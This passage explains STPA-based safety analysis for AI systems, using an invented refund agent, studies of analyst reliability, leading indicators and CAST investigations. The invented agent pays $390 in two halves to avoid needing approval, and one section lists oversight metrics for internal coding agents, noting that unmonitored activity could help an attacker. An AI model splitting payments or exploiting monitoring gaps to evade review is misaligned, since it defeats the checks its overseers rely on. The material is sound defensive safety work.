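The tool can have several AI models analyze the same system and then compare their analyses. An early version matched items by their identifiers, so it reported 100% disagreement when the models gave the same controllers different names and no identifiers matched.

A company that has a language model regenerate its control structure after each change could run into the same problem. Comparing the new structure with the old one by identifier might show that everything had changed when nothing had. The comparison could also match items that are different. If CA-4 used to mean "suspend agent" and the new analysis gives that identifier to "place hold", the comparison will treat them as the same control action.

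The developers of Constitutional Meta-STPA replaced identifiers with a comparison of words. For two descriptions with word sets A and B, the score is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The tool ignores very common words and accepts the best pairs that score above 0.4. This finds matches despite small differences in wording, but it can miss synonyms. For example, "operations team suspends agent" and "support staff pause bot" share no words and score 0. The tool can also match phrases that differ in an important way. "Reviewer approves refunds above $200" and "reviewer approves refunds above $1,000" share four of their six distinct words and score 0.67, so the tool would pair them despite the higher threshold.

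A comparison by meaning used another AI model to represent each sentence as numbers. Its match rates for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints were 43 to 61 percentage points higher than those of the word comparison. Both methods were applied to the same analyses, so any figure for how much a structure has changed depends heavily on how the software matches items. Nobody checked the pairs against safety engineers' judgement.

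Regenerating an analysis can also create differences when the system hasn't changed. The researchers wrote three descriptions of their own tool, with the same components but with 66, 227 and 490 words. The resulting analyses had 60, 48 and 80 UCAs. A company that only rewrote its documentation could therefore appear to have changed its system. Results can also vary between runs on the same description. Over three runs on the tool, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 253 UCAs on average, with a standard deviation of about 17.

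It is safer to have the language model propose edits to the existing record. The model would keep the old identifiers, assign new ones only to new items, and give a reason for each deletion. Git can show these edits line by line, and an engineer can accept or reject each one. A fresh analysis is still useful as a second opinion. If it contains a control action that the record lacks, someone should check whether the real system has that action, as Codethink did with "pause".

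## Checking that the structure is accurate

A control structure can be wrong from the day it is drawn. Suppose two analysts draw the refund agent separately. One makes the payment provider a controller because it can refuse a payment, and the other leaves it inside the "payment accounts" box. Both choices are defensible. But if the warehouse staff have a button that orders a refund and only one analyst draws it, the other has made a mistake, which a visit to the warehouse would reveal.

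### How far analysts agree

STPA is often criticised as subjective, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* largely accepts this. It says that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure and list different hazards, because setting a boundary and deciding what counts as a controller take judgement. It argues that this is true of all qualitative safety methods, and that STPA is designed to make the judgements open to audit rather than remove them. Diemert and Weber also found that a structure depends on the analyst's perspective. Building theirs in fixed steps often made them return to the source documents to confirm details, which may help analysts agree.

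The few measurements of agreement between analyses are discouraging. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) measured whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and whether their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the other two methods did no better. If analysts cannot closely reproduce their own work, this year's control structure may differ from last year's even if the system has not changed.

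STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), in which four analysts each applied a different method to the same hypothetical workplace. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the risks in a benchmark analysis and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But because only one analyst used each method, the result may be due to the analyst rather than to STPA.

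Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report a more favourable result from aviation in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. In their test, people with standard STPA training analysed an aircraft's engine control system and consistently found the same critical flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hulme and colleagues, since analysts can agree on a few serious flaws even if their long lists of findings are very different.

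Agreement between analysts is also a limited test of accuracy, because two analysts who rely on the same outdated manual may draw the same wrong structure.

### Nine analyses by students

The best-controlled comparison with older methods took place at the University of Stuttgart in autumn 2014. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group ended each session with an agreed list of software safety requirements, which gave three lists per method.

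| Average per session | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time needed | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), but it also took longer. These differences were all statistically significant. The students did not know the hypotheses, and the groups worked in separate rooms.

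The three figures in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that they measure only the relative lengths of the methods' lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not check the lists against an independent set of correct requirements, so a long list of doubtful requirements would have scored well. They did not compare the groups' control structures either. When they asked whether each method's diagrams or tables were easy to draw, the most common answer was "strongly agree" for fault trees and FMEA, and neutral for STPA.

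### Whether the extra work pays

Another objection is that STPA takes too much work. Leveson and Thomas reply that it took much less time and money than older methods in comparisons. But in the Stuttgart experiment, beginners took 22 minutes longer with STPA than with FMEA and 28 minutes longer than with fault trees. They also wrote more requirements, and wrote them about 10% faster than the FMEA groups.

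Part of the claimed saving comes from starting STPA before a detailed design exists, when flaws are still cheap to fix. A two-hour exercise on a finished design cannot test this. The aviation specialists Thomas and Van Houdt consulted also saw an opportunity to reduce the cost of safety assessments, but this was their judgement rather than a measured result.

The experiment left out the cost of an expert facilitator, which an STPA team typically needs, according to the same report. People usually need years of experience on large projects to fill that role. The concepts are easier to learn. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran six seminars and four workshops on STPA for its staff and found that they could learn them. A small shop with one refund agent could probably train somebody in the concepts, but would have to hire a facilitator.

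### What a full table can miss

The objection that analysts cannot know what they have left out is harder to answer. Defenders reply that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. The Stuttgart result fits that claim poorly, because the STPA groups covered on average only 70% of the types of requirement that the three methods together produced. However, the participants were students with two hours of training, so the study is a weak test of the claim.

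In Thomas and Van Houdt's project, about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, ICAO and NASA, applied STPA to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and learned only after their analysis which problems had appeared in operation. In a survey, most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current methods, but they already knew what had gone wrong with that aircraft.

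The project was small and did not cover a full certification. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. Their report gives the survey results in detail but does not tally the flaws that each method found and missed.

The engine control example mentioned above is more persuasive, because the analysis came before the incidents. Engineers had designed, reviewed and flight-tested the system for two years when an STPA found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Other engine controls with the same intended functions later won approval without STPA. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, such systems twice shut down both engines in operation, in the way the STPA had predicted.

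Checks within the analysis cannot show that the structure is complete, so somebody has to compare the structure with the system to find missing controllers. When the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* analysed itself, it produced 156 UCAs. Every UCA was linked to a hazard and a constraint, and every hazard was linked to at least one UCA. But the tool's ordinary code creates these links automatically, so they don't show whether the structure includes every controller. The language model also marked none of the 156 slots as not applicable. In version 1 of the refund agent, three of the 16 cells could not apply, so the model may well have filled slots that it should have left empty.

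### Assumptions that somebody watches

The comparison has to be repeated because a structure that was accurate at first can stop matching the system. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the structure. She uses "leading indicator" to mean a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak.

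One of her examples is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Both the air traffic controller and TCAS can tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and if their instructions conflict, pilots are supposed to follow TCAS. The designers of this arrangement relied on airlines to train pilots to do this, but the airline involved had long failed to do so, and apparently nobody was checking. The Swiss control centre handling the flights was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done so at night. Staff rosters and training records could have revealed these problems, which a diagram of the intended control structure would not have shown.

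In Leveson's method, analysts write down each assumption, choose an indicator that would show if it failed, assign someone to watch that indicator, and plan the response in advance. For each indicator, they record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it no longer holds.

Deciding on the response in advance matters because people tend to explain away warnings that are stressful or conflict with other goals. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit reported most of the practices that later led directly to the disaster, but the company did not make sure they were corrected. The plant had also switched off the refrigeration for its most dangerous chemical and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. For similar reasons, Leveson suggests that the person watching an indicator may need to be independent of the project's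 managers.

Leveson would consider any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without first estimating how likely that is. This produces a long list, but most items do not need constant attention. Engineers can protect some assumptions through the design, for example with an interlock, and prepare a fallback in case others fail. Others need checking only after a particular event, which she calls a signpost. For an AI agent, the arrival of a new AI model is an obvious signpost.

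There is modest evidence that this is practical. Analysts using an early version of the approach identified 250 risks in a new safety organisation at NASA, and most of them did not need continual assessment. Before NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia*, it collected 600 metrics a month, none of which helped predict the accident. At a drinking water plant, a related method called EWaSAP produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and its managers and staff adopted 14. These cases show that people can find indicators they consider useful, but not that the indicators prevent accidents. Leveson calls her experience of documenting the assumptions behind TCAS anecdotal.

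### One indicator for the refund agent

Suppose the invented shop becomes uneasy about having raised its approval threshold to $1,000. It decides to delay every refund between $200 and $1,000 for four hours, so that the reviewer can cancel it. "Cancel refund" is a new control action with its own four cells in the UCA table, and it protects the shop only if the reviewer looks in time. The record for this assumption might read:

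| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The reviewer sees at least 95% of delayed refunds before the four hours are up |
| How to check | Compare the time when the reviewer opened each refund with the time when the agent paid it |
| When to check | Every morning, for the previous day |
| Who checks | An auditor outside the operations team |
| Response below 95% | Bring in a second reviewer the same day |
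| Response below 80% | Also keep unopened refunds on hold until someone has seen them |

In an ordinary week the shop delays 400 refunds and the reviewer opens 380 of them in time, or 95%. In the week after Christmas the shop delays 600 and the reviewer opens 420 in time, or 70%. The number that go out before the reviewer opens them rises from 20 to 180. A manager who looked only at the number opened in time would see an improvement, from 380 to 420.

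The check is daily because a weekly figure can hide a bad day. If the reviewer sees all 340 weekday refunds but only 40 of the 60 weekend refunds, the share seen for the week is 95%, even though the reviewer missed a third of the weekend refunds.

The response below 80% stops the shop from paying unseen refunds, but it could also keep honest customers waiting past the promised date, which is hazard H-2. The shop therefore has to analyse the response like any other control action and make sure that the second reviewer can clear the queue in time.

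A reviewer may open a wrong refund and still not notice the error. To measure how often this happens, the shop could plant 20 false refund cases a month on test accounts and count how many the reviewer cancels. If the reviewer cancels 18, the catch rate is 90%. Multiplying that rate by the share of refunds seen in time shows that the reviewer would stop about 86% of wrong refunds in the ordinary week and 63% after Christmas, assuming that the reviewer is just as careful when busy. With only 20 test cases, one more miss would lower the catch rate by five percentage points, so the auditor should look at several months together.

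### Metrics for coding agents

The researchers behind *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* propose similar measurements for AI companies that use coding agents internally. The proposal comes from their study of how safeguards wear down, and would give auditors evidence that a one-off description of the safeguards cannot. They suggest that companies periodically report:

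- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the volume of code changes by agents compared with what reviewers can handle, with samples of review quality
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

Each measure needs a careful definition. In the earlier example of the weakened login check, the intervention came two hours after the alert but four hours and 40 minutes after the harmful change. A company that reported only the time from alert to intervention would leave out the two hours and 40 minutes before the alert.

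The volume of changes is hard to interpret without knowing the reviewers' capacity. If agents submit 500 changes a week and reviewers can read only 400 carefully, either the reviewers skim or the queue grows. Samples of review quality should show which is happening. The age of exceptions matters because ten exceptions that engineers granted last week for one job are less worrying than ten that have been open for two years.

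Some of these figures would help an attacker if published in full, for example by showing which activity nobody monitors. The researchers therefore recommend two tiers of disclosure. The public would get aggregated or redacted indicators in safety reports, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted firm, would get the full data in confidence. The researchers don't propose thresholds, so an auditor can see that a figure is getting worse but not when it has become unacceptable. Nobody has yet tried the metrics on a real company's data.

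### Testing the arrows

Leveson recommends checking assumptions with audits, surveys and automatically collected data. In a software system, most of the interactions shown as arrows in a control structure leave records that an analyst can inspect. The checks below apply her advice to the refund agent.

Permission records show who can send a command. The analyst lists every account that can call the payment function and compares the list with the drawing. If the list includes a warehouse account that the drawing omits, the drawing is missing a controller. If the reviewer's account can no longer reject refunds, the drawing shows a control action that no longer exists.

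An analyst can check logs to see whether people and software use the control actions and feedback drawn as arrows, and whether the controlled process responds. For "set refund limit", the analyst can look up the last change to the limit and check that the agent has made no payment above it since. For feedback, a log may show that the daily record of refunds reached the operations team's inbox, but not that anyone read it.

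An emergency control action may not appear in the logs because nobody has ever used it, but a drill can test it. The operations team could suspend the agent while it works on test orders, measure how long it takes to stop, and check whether payments already in the queue still go out. To test the feedback, the auditor could arrange a duplicate refund to a test account without telling the team, and record how long it takes someone to notice.

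Drills can also reveal a channel that has failed silently. On the night of the Überlingen collision, maintenance work had disabled the sound that warned the air traffic controller of a conflict, and he didn't know. He might have found out from a short test at the start of his shift.

None of these checks will find a controller who acts only by speaking to people. If a sales manager persuades the operations team not to suspend the agent during a busy weekend, the manager influences a safety decision without any account or permission. Analysts have to interview the team to learn about this influence.

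### Learning from incidents

When something goes wrong, the company can correct the structure with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. CAST starts from a loss that has happened rather than from possible losses. Investigators reconstruct the control structure as it was at the time and ask why each controller's behaviour made sense given its model of the system and the feedback it had.

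The refund agent paid $390 in two halves to a customer whose refund needed approval. Under CAST, an investigator would examine the agent but also ask why the reviewer received no request, why the weekly totals did not reveal the problem to the operations team, and who approved the new AI model without testing for split payments. An investigator who looked only at the agent would blame the model and miss these questions. The answers would show what to correct in the STPA record, for example that the operations team needs feedback that groups payments by order.

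Leveson adds questions about the indicators. If none gave warning, the company should ask whether nobody had checked the relevant indicator or nobody had identified one. If one did give warning, the company should ask why nobody acted effectively. The reason for one omission may point to others. If the shop's analysts never recorded any assumption about how the AI model behaves, they probably missed more than split payments.

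CAST's results also need checking. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared CAST with two other methods and found no meaningful difference overall in how consistently analysts reproduced their own results. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme reports that results from all three methods matched an expert's reference analysis only moderately well, which the study calls unsatisfactory. It would be sensible to have a second analyst review a CAST investigation before anyone changes the approved structure. Incidents are also an incomplete source of corrections, because people do not report all their errors.

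### Legal duties to update

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to keep their risk work up to date, though neither requires STPA. Article 9 of the EU Act requires risk management for high-risk AI systems to continue throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating. Providers must also consider data they gather after the system is on the market, which could include leading indicators. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so providers have to check which date applies to their type of system.

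SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable AI models to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could meet these requirements and still have an outdated control structure, since its agents' permissions may change every week. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose operating data such as review capacity or the age of exceptions. The invented shop probably would not have to update its analysis under either law, because a refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk and the shop does not develop AI models.
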